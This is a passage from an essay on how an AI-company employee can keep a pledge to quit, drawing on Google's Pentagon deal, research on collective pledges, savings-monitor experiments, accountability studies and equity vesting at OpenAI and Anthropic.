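However, Nolan (2026) reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that, according to experts, the Pentagon has no enforceable obligation to respect the contract's limits. Turner argues that a company supports autonomous weapons if it supplies its best AI to a military that wants such weapons and gives up the right to refuse. Google may never learn how the Pentagon uses its models, but in Turner's view, this does not absolve it of responsibility.

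He is right that the signers had promised not to *support* such weapons as well as not to build them. But nobody had said in 2018 what counted as support or who would decide, so the pledge had the same defects as Ruth's first exit condition. Each signer could judge their own case while holding a job they wanted to keep.

It also contained no instruction for the situation they were in. Someone who promises not to support a weapon may have to leave when her employer starts supporting it, or may think it enough to stay off the project. Ruth's pledge is better in this respect because whether she still works for the company is harder to dispute.

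### What the signers did

Turner had decided that a petition alone wouldn't change Google's policy. He thought a few stars do much of the important work in AI and that the company could easily survive losing a hundred ordinary engineers. Dean was by then Google's chief scientist and one of the leaders of its Gemini models, so Turner concentrated on him. About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to do everything in his power to stop a deal without red lines.

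In March 2026 Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, while his own company stayed silent. Turner quotes a New York Times report that the Google signatures on the brief made some officials more wary of relying on Google, because it had dropped a military contract in 2018 and they feared it might do so again. The signatures therefore had some effect, even though they didn't stop the deal.

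Over lunch that month, Turner proposed that Dean lead a body to review military contracts, but Dean didn't take up the idea. Turner then sent Hassabis a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight arrangements. Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They passed him to more junior colleagues, and he had received no answer when Google signed.

Turner left on 9 June 2026 without another job. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, he writes that signers who stayed had three honest options: explain how staying was consistent with the pledge, say that they no longer held it and why, or quit. He objected most to people who kept the credit for having signed and said nothing. He argues that if signers break a promise and nobody seems to mind, people will take their next promise less seriously.

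Hassabis has defended Google's change of principles in general terms, saying that the world had become more dangerous, that companies need to work with governments, and that the benefits must still substantially outweigh the harm. Turner objects that this isn't really a principle, because a principle rules something out beforehand so that people can't talk themselves into it later. But Hassabis was defending a policy, which isn't quite the same as explaining how he understood his own pledge.

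Google also seems to have declined at least one military project on ethical grounds. Turner cites a Bloomberg report that in February 2026 the company dropped out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. The company's official reason was a lack of resources, but the decision followed an internal ethics review. Someone at Google could argue that staying had done some good in this case.

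On 5 August, 100 days after the deal, Google announced that Dean was leaving after 27 years to start a company with three colleagues. Turner added a note to his essay saying that Dean had honored his pledge, but acknowledged that no public information linked his departure to the Pentagon. Dean gave other reasons, including the fun and freedom of a startup. Google will invest in the new company and supply it with cloud computing, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*. Hassabis stepped down as chief executive the same day but stayed on as chairman, and Google said this was unconnected to Dean's departure.

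Dean's departure is therefore poor evidence that the pledge worked. His conduct may now be consistent with it, but that could be a coincidence. Many others were leaving at the time, and current and former staff told Fortune (2026) that the causes included poaching by rivals, low morale and the appeal of shares in companies that had not yet gone public.

Several people said they resigned because of Google's military work. René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android security, left in the summer, saying that management had lost its moral compass. Sofia Liguori was a research engineer who worked on AI for electrical grids. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reports that she used sick leave and holiday to stop working the day after the deal became public, and resigned in October. Turner gave his conscience as his reason, not a pledge he had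 made. He kept a recurring phone reminder with a picture of Alex Pretti, whom federal agents had killed in January. His anger at that killing had started his campaign.

Nobody can calculate from this how often people keep such pledges, because most of the 5,218 signers don't work at Google and never had to choose. None of the senior signers who did have to choose is known to have left because of the pledge, although one or two may have pressed their objections in private. Ruth should probably build Turner's demand into her own promise, by promising that if she is still in the job on 1 January 2030, she will publish either an explanation of why staying is consistent with her pledge or a statement that she has abandoned it. That wouldn't force her to leave, but it would rule out the easiest option, which is to say nothing.

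### Evidence from other pledges

Most research on public commitments concerns things like saving energy, exercising and studying. Reviews that pool many experiments have generally found that making a commitment or setting a goal helps somewhat, and tends to help more when done publicly. Another review found that tracking progress works better when people report it to others. But the reviews often compared public promises in one experiment with private ones in another, and those experiments differed in other ways too. The studies also mostly followed people for weeks or months, during which they had many small chances to act, whereas Ruth has one very expensive chance after three years.

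An announcement can also backfire. In experiments published in 2009, Peter Gollwitzer and three colleagues had students who wanted a certain identity, such as that of a lawyer, write down something they intended to do toward it. Among strongly committed students, those whose intentions the experimenter took notice of then put less effort into relevant work than those whose intentions went unnoticed. The researchers proposed that recognition from others made the students feel they had already partly become what they wanted to be.

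The students had only a short time to work, so the effect may not last for years. Still, the temptation is real for Ruth. If she tells everyone at a conference she is going to be a safety researcher, they may start to treat her as one while she keeps making training runs cheaper. She would do better to announce a step she hasn't taken yet, such as applying to the nonprofit by May 2029, and ask people to check whether she took it.

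An audience can also influence who makes a promise. Christine Exley and Jeffrey Naecker ran a field experiment in which people could agree to give up money if they failed to do something. More of them agreed when others would see their choice. So people may accept a commitment to look good, as some politicians probably did with term limits, rather than because they think they need it. If Ruth's friends all sign a pledge at a party, the number of signatures will overstate how many of them are determined to leave.

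Giving What We Can has a longer record. Its members publicly pledge to give at least a tenth of their income to effective charities, usually for the rest of their working lives. The organization has found that fewer members report donations as the years pass, but that those who still report tend to give more. The average donation can therefore stay steady even as many members drop out or stop reporting. Some who stop reporting may still be giving, so nobody knows exactly how many have kept the pledge.

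That is encouraging for a charity, which can make up for a lapsed donor with a generous one, but nobody can make up for Ruth if she stays in her job. Members also get a new chance to keep their pledge every year, and giving away a tenth of one's income is a much smaller change than giving up a career. One important similarity is that they, like Ruth, chose to bind themselves out of moral conviction.

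### Promising to leave if others do

Ruth may be willing to leave with her colleagues but not alone. If ten of them left together, she would lose fewer friends and the company would notice. She could sign a conditional pledge, which would bind her only if enough colleagues signed too.

Turner's plan had an informal version of this. Several senior employees had indicated they would take a firm stand with Pichai if Dean did. As far as outsiders know, Dean never threatened to leave, so the others never had to decide whether to follow through.

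In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed why such situations are hard to judge from outside. In his model, each person joins an action, such as a riot, once a certain number of others have joined. Suppose that among 100 engineers doing capabilities work, one will stop alone, two will stop once 2 others have, and the rest need 3, 4, 5 and so on up to 99. If they act in turn, only the first engineer stops, because everyone else is waiting for at least two people. If they all make a conditional pledge at the same moment, all 100 stop, because each has 99 others with her and no one needs more.

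If just one of the two engineers who need 2 others to stop first had needed only 1, the whole group would have stopped without any pledge. Yet an observer who saw only one resignation might conclude that the other 99 were content. This is a good reason not to infer much from the small number of people who have left AI companies in protest.

A small private agreement can sometimes achieve as much as a pledge that everyone signs. One person has already stopped, so the two engineers who each need 2 others now need only each other. If they agree to stop together, three people have stopped, the engineer who needs 3 follows, and so on up to 100.

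But losing one person can also undo most of it. Suppose the company offers a large bonus to the engineer who needs 30 others, and she decides to stay whatever happens. The engineer who needs 99 others can now have at most 98, so she stays as well. That leaves too few for the one who needs 98, and so on, until only 30 engineers are still willing to leave.

| What happens | How many stop |
|---|---|
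| Everyone acts in turn | 1 |
| The two who need 2 others agree to stop together first | 100 |
| All 100 make a conditional pledge at once | 100 |
| The same pledge, but the engineer who needs 30 others won't take part | 30 |

Turner expected that Google could break up a large coalition by offering its more senior members $15 million each to stay. If a few accepted, the rest would no longer know who was still committed. This is partly why he built his plan around Dean alone, although the plan then depended entirely on one man.

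Granovetter's model also assumes that people want to join once enough others have. Some engineers may instead prefer that everyone else stops while they stay, since they could then expect higher pay and faster promotion. A conditional pledge gives such people no new reason to stop. They might sign it and then break it when it took effect.

### The May 2026 proposal

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* suggests that employees of frontier AI companies pledge to step away from capabilities work for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees at every such company sign. Signers could take a sabbatical or unpaid leave, walk out against company policy, or come to the office and refuse to work on anything but safety. The proposal does not set *N* or *K*, and it begins with a survey to find out whether any version would attract enough signers.

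It was partly inspired by biologists who agreed to halt research on "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of the usual molecules, because they couldn't rule out a catastrophe. AI researchers would give up far more money than the biologists, and their employers are racing each other.

A single *N* is simpler than asking each person for her own number, but it is hard to choose. If *N* is 20, someone who wants 200 colleagues with her won't sign, and if it is 500, the pledge may never take effect. The pledge also counts everyone equally, so twenty junior engineers would matter as much as the twenty people who run the largest training projects.

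Requiring *N* signers at every company makes the pledge fairer but much less likely to take effect. The proposal names seven companies as possible participants, including Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. If each had an 80% chance of reaching *N*, independently of the others, the chance that all seven would reach it would be about 21%, or about 33% for the five American and British companies alone. The real odds could be better, since news of strong support at one company might encourage people at another. But a company whose staff never sign could prevent the whole pause.

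Dropping the Chinese companies would make the pledge easier to trigger, but some people would refuse to sign for fear that China would catch up. Chinese researchers might face scrutiny from their government as well as trouble at work. The proposal leaves open whether a version without them would still be worthwhile.

Demand for something like this may have grown since May. In November, *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026) described an Axios report, based on more than two dozen interviews, that some researchers at the two companies thought all training of new models should stop. But the sources were anonymous, and a researcher who won't give her name to a reporter may hesitate to put it on a list that could become public.

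### Checking names and protecting signers

The organizers would have to confirm that each signer works where she claims to, or outsiders could push the total past *N*. The obvious check is to email her work address, but her employer may be able to see the message. According to the proposal, there is probably no way to verify employment without risk. The organizers would keep names secret until the pledge took effect and publish only a running total for each company, without naming the company. Signers would need to withdraw if they changed jobs.

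Running totals would help signers prepare by saving money or arranging leave. The companies could see the totals too, and could offer bonuses or threaten dismissals just before the total reached *N*. The organizers could reduce this problem by rounding the totals or publishing them only once a month, though signers would then have less warning.

A three-month walkout would be especially risky for foreign researchers. The proposal cites an estimate that about two-thirds of top AI researchers in the US were educated elsewhere. Some of them hold an H-1B visa, which ties them to an employer. If they were fired for walking out, they would have 60 days to find another sponsor and could be forced to leave the country. They might still be able to join by taking approved leave or by working only on safety, if their manager allowed it.

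The risk of retaliation is hard to judge. Liguori told the BBC that people at Google feared for their careers and felt watched, and that in principle she may never criticize the company (王, 2026, *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*, in Chinese). Google replied that it has safe channels for raising concerns and strict policies against any retaliation. A former employee who resigned over Project Maven told Nolan that Google had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, making it harder for staff to organize. She also thought that layoffs across the industry had weakened employees. Signers might reasonably worry about their next promotion even if no company punished anyone.

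### A threat backed by a job offer

AI researchers have already made one effective threat to leave together. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, on 17 November 2023. Within days, more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees had signed a letter saying that they might leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated him. Microsoft had assured them that it had jobs for everyone. Altman returned less than a week after his dismissal, and most of the board left.

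The threat was credible because the staff would have lost relatively little by carrying it out. They could have continued similar work with the same colleagues. Each could see that nearly everyone else had signed, so nobody had to fear leaving alone. Many also had a financial reason to want Altman back, since a planned sale of employees' shares was at risk if the company fell apart.

Almost all of this would be different for people moving to safety work. No nonprofit could hire 700 people at short notice, let alone pay them like a frontier company. People who moved would give up their usual work, and many would give up valuable shares. The OpenAI staff were also threatening to continue capabilities work elsewhere, so their letter is weak evidence of how many would stop doing it.

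Funders of safety research could strengthen a conditional pledge by promising in advance to pay signers for six months and help them find jobs, and some could offer to sponsor visas. This would be expensive for hundreds of people but feasible for ten or twenty. A reader of Turner's essay similarly urged him to join a major safety organization that would cover his expenses, so that others could see that someone would support them if they left.

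Ruth should be careful about making her departure conditional. If she promises to leave in 2029 provided that ten colleagues come with her, and only six agree, she has an excuse to stay. A temporary pause wouldn't complete her plan either, because she could return to her old job after the *K* months. She should keep her December date whatever the others do, and use a conditional pledge only to leave sooner.

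## Advisers and friends outside the company

Ruth's two friends in safety research have agreed to question her every six months about whether she should still be in the job. Unlike a colleague who pledges to leave with her, they don't earn the same kind of salary as she does or hear the same arguments over lunch. They can't make her resign, so this is a soft commitment too, but they can notice an excuse and argue with it.

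### Three jobs for an outsider

The easiest thing for outside friends to do is stay in touch. If Ruth has dinner every month with people who worry about AI risk, she has friends she wouldn't lose by resigning, and she hears replies to her colleagues' arguments. This weakens social embedding and makes it harder for her beliefs to drift unnoticed, which is why 80,000 Hours, Todd and Gao all recommend outside ties. Staying in touch does little about procrastination, because friends can see her every month for years without asking when she is leaving.

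A friend can have the separate role of asking Ruth at set times whether her plan still holds. This works against status-quo bias because she has to compare her job with the alternatives at least twice a year. Asking about a particular step, such as an application, can also work against procrastination, because she has to admit it if she hasn't taken that step.

An outsider can also decide whether one of Ruth's exit conditions has been met, because Ruth is tempted to read them leniently. This matters most when her beliefs are changing, and the friend needs more information for it than for any other job.

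She may want one person to judge whether her conditions for leaving have been met and another to confide in. If one friend does both, she may stop mentioning her doubts.

No AI researcher seems to have published an account of such an arrangement and its results. Gao's pledge includes letting outsiders criticize one's plans, but it doesn't specify who should ask, how often, or what happens if they are unconvinced. The best measurements of how well such arrangements work come from people trying to save money.

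### Savings monitors in India

In *Social Networks, Reputation, and Commitment*, Breza and Chandrasekhar (2019) helped about 1,300 people from 60 villages in the Indian state of Karnataka to set a six-month savings goal and open an account. Some savers also got a monitor, another villager who learned every two weeks how much they had saved. In half of the villages the researchers assigned monitors at random, and in the other half savers chose their own from a pool of volunteers.

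In the villages with random assignment, having a monitor raised people's total savings by 36%, though the estimate is imprecise. About 14% of savers with a monitor reached their goal, compared with about 7% of those without. Staff visited every saver every two weeks to check the account and remind them of the goal, so the monitors' effect was in addition to any effect of the reminders. Fifteen months after the experiment ended, the difference in savings was about as large, but less certain.

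Reputation seems to explain part of this. Of the monitors, 63% told other people how their saver was doing, and savers did better with a monitor who was well connected in the village or socially close to them. In the researchers' model, a person saves if

*q* × (*y*₁ − *y*₀) > *c*,

where *c* is the cost of saving and *q* is the number of people she will later deal with who have heard how she did. The term in brackets is how much better each of them treats her if she succeeded.

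The same reasoning applies to Ruth's leaving date. In the earlier example, she leaves on time only if the embarrassment of missing the date totals about 2.3 units. If only one friend will ever know, that friend's opinion must be worth 2.3 units to her. If the friend would tell 30 people she hopes to work with, each person's opinion only has to be worth just under 0.08 units.

A discreet friend may be the wrong person to monitor whether Ruth leaves by her chosen date. She could let one well-connected adviser tell anyone whether she has left, but have them keep everything else she says private.

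The results for savers who chose their own monitors are harder to interpret. They were about six percentage points more likely to reach their goal than neighbors in the same villages who had no monitor, but they saved no more in total. Those neighbors, however, saved considerably more than people without monitors in the other villages. Breza and Chandrasekhar suspect that letting people choose led to more conversations about saving, which their neighbors joined or overheard. If so, the chosen monitors worked, but the comparison with those neighbors doesn't show it. Or people may have chosen monitors who did little for them.

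The researchers' theory suggests a risk in letting people choose their own monitors, since someone who expects to fail would prefer a monitor whom few people listen to. In practice, savers tended to choose people who were both close to them and well connected, according to an earlier version of the study, *Social Networks, Reputation and Commitment* (Breza and Chandrasekhar, 2015).

Villagers depend on their neighbors for loans and work, and Breza and Chandrasekhar doubt that monitors would have much effect in cities, where people have other options. Ruth has other options too, because she can win the respect of her colleagues instead. But she wants a job in safety research, which is a small field, so her reputation there matters to her. Another difference is that the savers had many small chances to act, while Ruth has only one big one.

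### Groups and text messages in Chile

*Saving more in groups* (Kast, Meier and Pomeranz, 2018) reports two experiments with small-business owners in Chile who already met regularly to repay loans. In the first, with 2,687 people, some groups let members announce a weekly savings goal. At each meeting, members checked one another's deposit slips and gave a sticker to anyone who had met the goal. People in these groups made 3.7 times as many deposits as people who were offered only an account, and their average balance nearly doubled. Offering other groups 5% interest instead of 0.3% made no difference to most people.

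The second experiment tested whether having other people watch made a difference. For three months, some of the 871 participants could get a weekly text message reporting whether they had made their deposit. One version also went to a "Savings Buddy" they chose. The other version involved no buddy and included the share of similar savers who had made a deposit, which was usually tiny.

The messages increased deposits with or without a buddy, and the buddy had no detectable additional effect. Over the three months, people in the control group made 0.14 deposits on average. Being offered messages with a buddy added 0.24 deposits, and being offered messages without one added 0.30. Lenient buddies don't explain why the buddy made no detectable difference, because the most common reason for picking a buddy was that the person was strict, and only 5% wanted someone relaxed and understanding. But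 a third chose a son or daughter, who may have found it hard to scold a parent.

Kast and colleagues didn't test a plain reminder, so it isn't clear which part of the messages helped. Still, the result suggests that Ruth may gain more from regular, factual feedback than from having somebody watch her. The messages came from the bank's records, so participants couldn't argue with them. Her friends could similarly ask to see the application she said she would send.

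The effect vanished when the messages stopped. In India it seemed to last, but the monitors had already changed what other villagers thought of the savers. If Ruth's friends stop asking in 2028, she probably can't count on the first two years of questions to get her to leave in 2029.

People also don't necessarily welcome this kind of help. Afzal, d'Adda and colleagues (2023), in *Demand for Commitment in Credit and Saving Contracts*, offered loans and savings plans to nearly 3,200 current and former microfinance clients in Pakistan. Some contracts included a phone call to a relative the day before each payment was due, a penalty for missing a payment, or both. These extras didn't increase the share of people who accepted, and for loans they reduced it, especially when the penalty and the calls were combined. The experiment measured what people would agree to, not what would have helped them.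 It suggests that Ruth should recruit her advisers before she starts the job, while she still wants them.

### Better thinking or better excuses

Ruth's friends will check whether she has sent an application and ask her to justify staying. She may respond by thinking harder or by preparing a better argument for staying. Psychologists call the expectation of having to justify oneself accountability. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews the research on when accountability reduces bias, has no effect on it, or makes it worse.

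People tend to make better decisions when they learn before deciding that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose opinion they don't know. They then look for objections themselves. If they learn this after making up their minds, they mostly look for ways to defend the decision.

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested three responses to accountability. People who knew their audience's view and hadn't yet taken a position moved toward that view. Those who didn't know the audience's view thought in more complex ways. Those who had already taken a position put their effort into defending it.

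Ruth knows what her friends in safety research think, so early on she may tell them what they want to hear. By 2029 she will have spent three years in the job, and their questions may only help her rehearse her reasons for staying. Her friends should therefore question her before she makes a decision, such as accepting a promotion, without giving their own opinions first. It would also help to include someone among her advisers whose view of AI risk she can't predict.

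Ruth will also have to justify herself to her manager. In an experiment with advertising professionals, *Do the Right Thing* found that accountability could lead them to emphasize what their most important audiences would accept over what was most accurate. If Ruth gives her manager one account of her plans and her friends another, neither conversation is helping her much. She could avoid this by giving her friends a short written statement of why she is still at the company that she wouldn't mind her manager reading.

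The friends should judge Ruth's reasoning on some questions and her results on others. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a chapter on managing employees, reviews experiments that favor judging how people reach decisions, but also points out blind spots in that research. It makes sense to examine Ruth's reasoning when an exit condition is disputed, but the friends should judge the leaving date only by whether she has left, because she could reason carefully every six months and never go.

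### Setting it up

Accountable Governance, a research project at Utrecht University, breaks the feeling of accountability into three questions that Ruth can also use to choose an adviser. She can consider whether she really expects the person to ask her to explain her decisions, whether she accepts their right to ask, and whether they know enough to judge her answer.

Her mother might pass the first two and fail the third, while a famous critic of AI companies might pass only the third. Good choices would include a safety researcher who understands the work of making training runs cheaper, or an old friend outside AI who knew her before she took the job and might notice that she has started talking like her colleagues. A former employee of the company could also help, because he will recognize the usual reasons for staying and may have used them himself.

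She should give each of them the same few pages in 2026, listing her leaving date, her exit conditions, the passages she copied from company policy, and the few exceptions that would justify staying. The pages should also give her reasons for the plan, so that her advisers and friends can tell later whether she has found good answers to those reasons or just forgotten them.

Twice a year is probably enough until 2029. In her last year, when she has applications to send, they should ask every month. They should also call within a week of any public event that might meet one of her conditions. The questions can be short:

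- Would you accept this job if the company offered it to you today?
- What have you done since we last spoke that makes leaving easier?
- What is the best argument you have heard for leaving, and who made it?

Friends procrastinate too, particularly over awkward conversations. Ruth should put every date in their calendars at the start and send her written answers a week before each call. If nothing arrives, they will know to ring her.

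They need her permission in advance to act on an evasive answer. "After this model ships" is evasive unless it comes with a date, and so is canceling twice. They could repeat the question in writing and give her two weeks to answer. If she still hasn't, that triggers the formal review. If she refuses the review, the well-connected friend may tell a few people she chose in 2026 that she has stopped answering. This would be unpleasant for everyone, so a friend who couldn't do it is better suited to the monthly dinners.

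The arrangement also has to last three years, and in that time an adviser may lose interest, quarrel with Ruth, or take a job at a frontier company. Ruth could write down two reserves at the start and let the remaining adviser choose between them, so that she can't replace a strict friend with a sympathetic colleague in 2029. For the same reason, any dismissal should take effect only after the next scheduled conversation.

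### What advisers can't hear

Ruth's contract will almost certainly forbid her to tell her friends about unreleased models, internal test results or security failures. Exit conditions often depend on these facts, but her friends can still judge a good deal without them.

| What they want to know | What they can use |
|---|---|
| Has she left? | Where she works and what her job is |
| Is she preparing to leave? | Applications, offers and savings |
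| Did the company weaken its safety policy? | The published versions, compared with her copy |
| Did it release a model above its own risk limit? | Public reports, which may omit important details |
| Did it use such a model internally? | Usually nothing until somebody discloses it |
| Has she changed her mind for good reasons? | Her arguments, apart from any secret evidence |

The missing facts matter a great deal if the friends are the only judges. In the earlier example, Ruth's own judgment led to an average loss of 1.88 units, compared with 1.23 for a preset rule. Suppose a friend applies that rule but hears about only a fraction *f* of the events that could trigger it, so that both justified exits and false alarms fall in proportion. The average loss is then

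3 − 1.77*f*.

The friend does better than Ruth alone only if *f* is above about 63%. If he hears about half of the events, the loss is 2.1, so she would do better to trust herself. If he still hears about only half, but she leaves whenever either of them thinks she should, the loss falls to about 1.5, assuming their mistakes are independent. In reality they will sometimes miss the same things, so the gain would be smaller. It would still be a good reason to use an outside judge in addition to her own judgment rather than in place of it.

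Ruth might try to get around the rules by asking her friend what he would think of a hypothetical company that ignored a certain kind of test result. This is risky if he knows where she works. Even her answers to a fixed yes-or-no question from him can reveal something. If she has said "no, nothing on my list has happened" five times and then says "I can't answer that", he has learned nearly as much as if she had told him. To be safe, she would have to decline to answer every time, which would tell him nothing.

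Ruth can usually tell a lawyer more. American law protects people who disclose trade secrets to a lawyer in confidence to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. But a company can cross one of her lines without breaking any law, and a lawyer who can explain her obligations may know little about AI. She can also discuss the facts with a trusted colleague who has the same access, but that colleague has much the same reasons to stay as she does. She could ask the colleague whether the event happened and ask the outsider what she had promised to do about it, as long as she passes no confidential details between them.

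Secrecy can also become an excuse for staying. Ruth may sincerely tell her friends that they would agree with her if they knew what she knew, and they would have no way to check. She could prevent this by agreeing at the start that facts she can't share may count as reasons to leave but never to stay. This rule would occasionally exclude a real reason to stay, but leaving by mistake would do her fairly little harm.

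### Advisers with interests of their own

Ruth is choosing the people who will check her, and nobody can fully solve that problem. She will naturally think of friends, who may have encouraged her to take the job. An adviser who told her in 2026 that the plan was sensible has a small stake in having been right. She could ask somebody who advised against the plan.

Advisers may also have interests that bias their advice. Dustin Moskovitz, who has funded much of the research on AI safety, was also an early investor in Anthropic. An organization that tests models may need access from AI companies, so its staff may hesitate to conclude that one of those companies has become intolerable. The nonprofit Ruth hopes to join also has an interest in her leaving, because it would like to hire her. Such people can still be useful advisers, but she should ask what they or their employers stand to lose,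 and avoid having two who depend on the same company.

Ruth's friends in safety research also influence her. In the San Francisco Bay Area, people who work on AI safety can share an office, a house and most of their weekends. One person in that community was bothered to find that he had picked up the gestures and speaking rhythm of those around him. Ruth could absorb her friends' pessimism without hearing a good argument for it, just as she could absorb her colleagues' optimism. Leaving to please her friends might still be the right decision, but it wouldn't show that she had thought about it.

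The groups in the Chilean savings experiment were good at getting people to meet a goal, but it may not have been the right goal. Participants were borrowing at an annual rate of about 90%, and Kast and colleagues couldn't say whether saving more was good for them, since many might have done better to pay off their debts. Ruth's advisers could pose a similar risk, so at least one should be someone who would tell her to stay if that were clearly the better choice.

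## Shares, savings and money put at stake

Ruth's friends can ask her twice a year why she is still in the job, but her company pays her to stay. Much of that pay comes as shares, and she gets more of them the longer she stays. She can also give herself a financial reason to leave by arranging to lose some money if she doesn't leave on time.

### How pay discourages leaving

Suppose Ruth's offer includes shares worth $1.6 million that vest, or become hers, gradually over four years. If she left after two years, she would keep about half. The schedule usually begins with a cliff, a date before which nothing vests. Walker (2025) explains in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* that under the standard arrangement the first 25% vests after a year, so someone who leaves after eleven months gets no shares.

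Many companies also award further batches of shares, called refresher grants, often once a year. Each has its own vesting schedule, so by the time Ruth has earned most of her first batch, she will be partway through two or three others.

Even vested shares can be hard to sell. Employees of a private company generally have to wait until it arranges a sale. When a company lists on a stock market, a lock-up stops most existing holders from selling for some months. But people who leave normally keep their vested shares and can sell them once the restriction ends. Ruth would gain nothing by staying through a lock-up, though she might easily feel she should.

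Her spending can also make it harder for her to leave. Suppose she saves $72,000, enough for a year at $6,000 a month. If she is spending $15,000 a month by 2029, the same savings will last less than five months. If the testing nonprofit would pay her $8,500 a month after tax, she would have to cut her spending by more than two-fifths to work there.

### Terms at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI cut its vesting cliff, the time new employees must work before they own any shares, from twelve months to six in April 2025 and abolished it that December, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). The company wanted new employees to take risks without fearing that they would lose their jobs before they had any shares, as Nusca (2025) reports in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*. The change also makes it cheaper to resign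 in the first few months, because employees who leave then no longer give up all their shares.

OpenAI is still private, so its staff depend on occasional sales to turn their shares into cash. In October 2025 about 600 of them sold $6.6 billion of shares, according to 36氪's *还没IPO，OpenAI 600名员工已套现66亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report. Sellers had to have held their shares for two years and could sell no more than $30 million each, a limit about 75 people reached. In August 2026 the company bought back about $7 billion more, this time from former as well as current employees (金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备* (2026), also in Chinese). People who left therefore didn't necessarily lose the chance to sell.

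OpenAI plans to list on the stock market, but Nolan reported in September that its timeline had slipped toward 2027. Someone who has decided to stay until the listing doesn't know how long that will be.

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) put the combined stake of the company's roughly 5,300 employees at $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each. People who joined early presumably have far more than recent recruits.

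Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). The lock-up lasts up to 180 days for most holders, which would be until 17 May 2027, and up to a year for the founders (Canelakes, *'Voluntary, revocable'*, 2026).

The restrictions end in stages. Directors, officers, and current and former staff, apart from the founders, could sell up to about 315 million shares on the first day of trading, and at most 10% of the group's locked-up holdings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) lists further releases on 15 December, 5 January, 19 January and 2 February. Another 1.7 billion shares follow after the company's annual results, and more follow about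 every two weeks after each set of results.

The listing should eventually make leaving easier, because once the lock-up ends, an employee will be able to sell vested shares and live on the money while looking for a safety job. Until then, she has a new series of dates to wait for and a share price to watch. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $87.64 two trading days later, a fall of 21%. Someone who hates selling after a fall may want to wait for the price to recover, but she could take another job while she waits.

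### There is always another vesting date

Suppose the shares in Ruth's offer vest in 16 equal parts of $100,000. The first two vest together on 15 August 2027, after a six-month cliff, and one more vests every three months after that. Each February from 2028, she also gets a refresher grant of $800,000, which vests at $50,000 a quarter over four years. These invented figures assume a constant share price.

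| If Ruth leaves on | Next vesting date | Shares due then | All the unvested shares she gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2027 | 15 February 2028 | $100,000 | $1.3 million |
| 31 December 2028 | 15 February 2029 | $150,000 | $1.55 million |
| 31 December 2029 | 15 February 2030 | $200,000 | $1.6 million |
| 31 December 2030 | 15 February 2031 | $250,000 | $1.45 million |
| 31 December 2031 | 15 February 2032 | $200,000 | $1.4 million |

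After three years, Ruth has received $1.6 million of shares and has another $1.6 million unvested. If she waits until February 2030, she collects $200,000 more. But the company also gives her a new grant that month, so her unvested shares rise to $2.2 million, and she will never have collected everything.

The right-hand column overstates the cost of leaving. Most of the $1.6 million is pay for work she hasn't done yet, and she would give up future pay whenever she left. If she leaves on 31 December, the only shares she will have worked for but not received are those for the roughly six weeks since 15 November, worth about $100,000. She could avoid that loss by setting her date at 16 November 2029 instead.

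Research on stock options suggests that people wait for their grants to vest before leaving. Serdar Aldatmaz, Paige Ouimet and Edward Van Wesep studied companies that gave options (rights to buy shares at a fixed price) to large numbers of ordinary employees. Fewer people quit after a grant, but the effect faded around the time the options vested. Companies may give such grants when they expect to do well, and people have less reason to leave a company that is doing well.

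Torsten Jochem, Tomislav Ladika and Zacharias Sautner avoided part of this problem by studying an accounting change in the mid-2000s. To avoid a charge against their profits, many American companies let their executives' options vest early. Chief executives were then more likely to leave voluntarily. Ruth isn't a chief executive, but the finding suggests that unvested shares keep people in their jobs. If each grant only delays departures, a company that makes a new grant every year can keep delaying them.

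### Two exits that cost money

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly as its systems became more powerful. OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it, and said in its paperwork that those who refused could lose their vested shares. Kokotajlo refused, expecting to lose shares that by his account made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After journalists reported on the agreements that May, OpenAI released former staff from the promise and said it wouldn't take back anyone's vested shares, so Kokotajlo kept his.

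He could have kept his shares by leaving quietly, so he was risking the money to be free to speak. Before Ruth accepts her offer, she should find out what the company will ask her to sign when she leaves, and whether it can affect shares that have already vested. She has promised to tell the public in January 2030 whether she has left, and such an agreement could make it expensive to say why.

Jacob Coxon gave up shares that hadn't vested. He told Axios' *Scoop* that he left Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, and that employees had to stay six months to receive any shares. Two more months would have earned him six months' worth. A minimum period like this, called a cliff, can keep someone at a company after they have decided to leave, because the last weeks before it ends are by far the best paid.

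Leaving early made Coxon more credible. Some people dismiss warnings from AI companies as a way of making the product sound powerful, but he could say, "I left before any of my equity vested." He still had shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he still had a financial stake in the industry.

Both men were willing to lose a lot of money, but their cases can't show how many others have stayed because they were unwilling to. Coxon had also been at Anthropic for only four months, too short a time to build up overlapping grants or many friendships. Ruth plans to leave after three years, when she will have both.

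### How large a forfeit has to be

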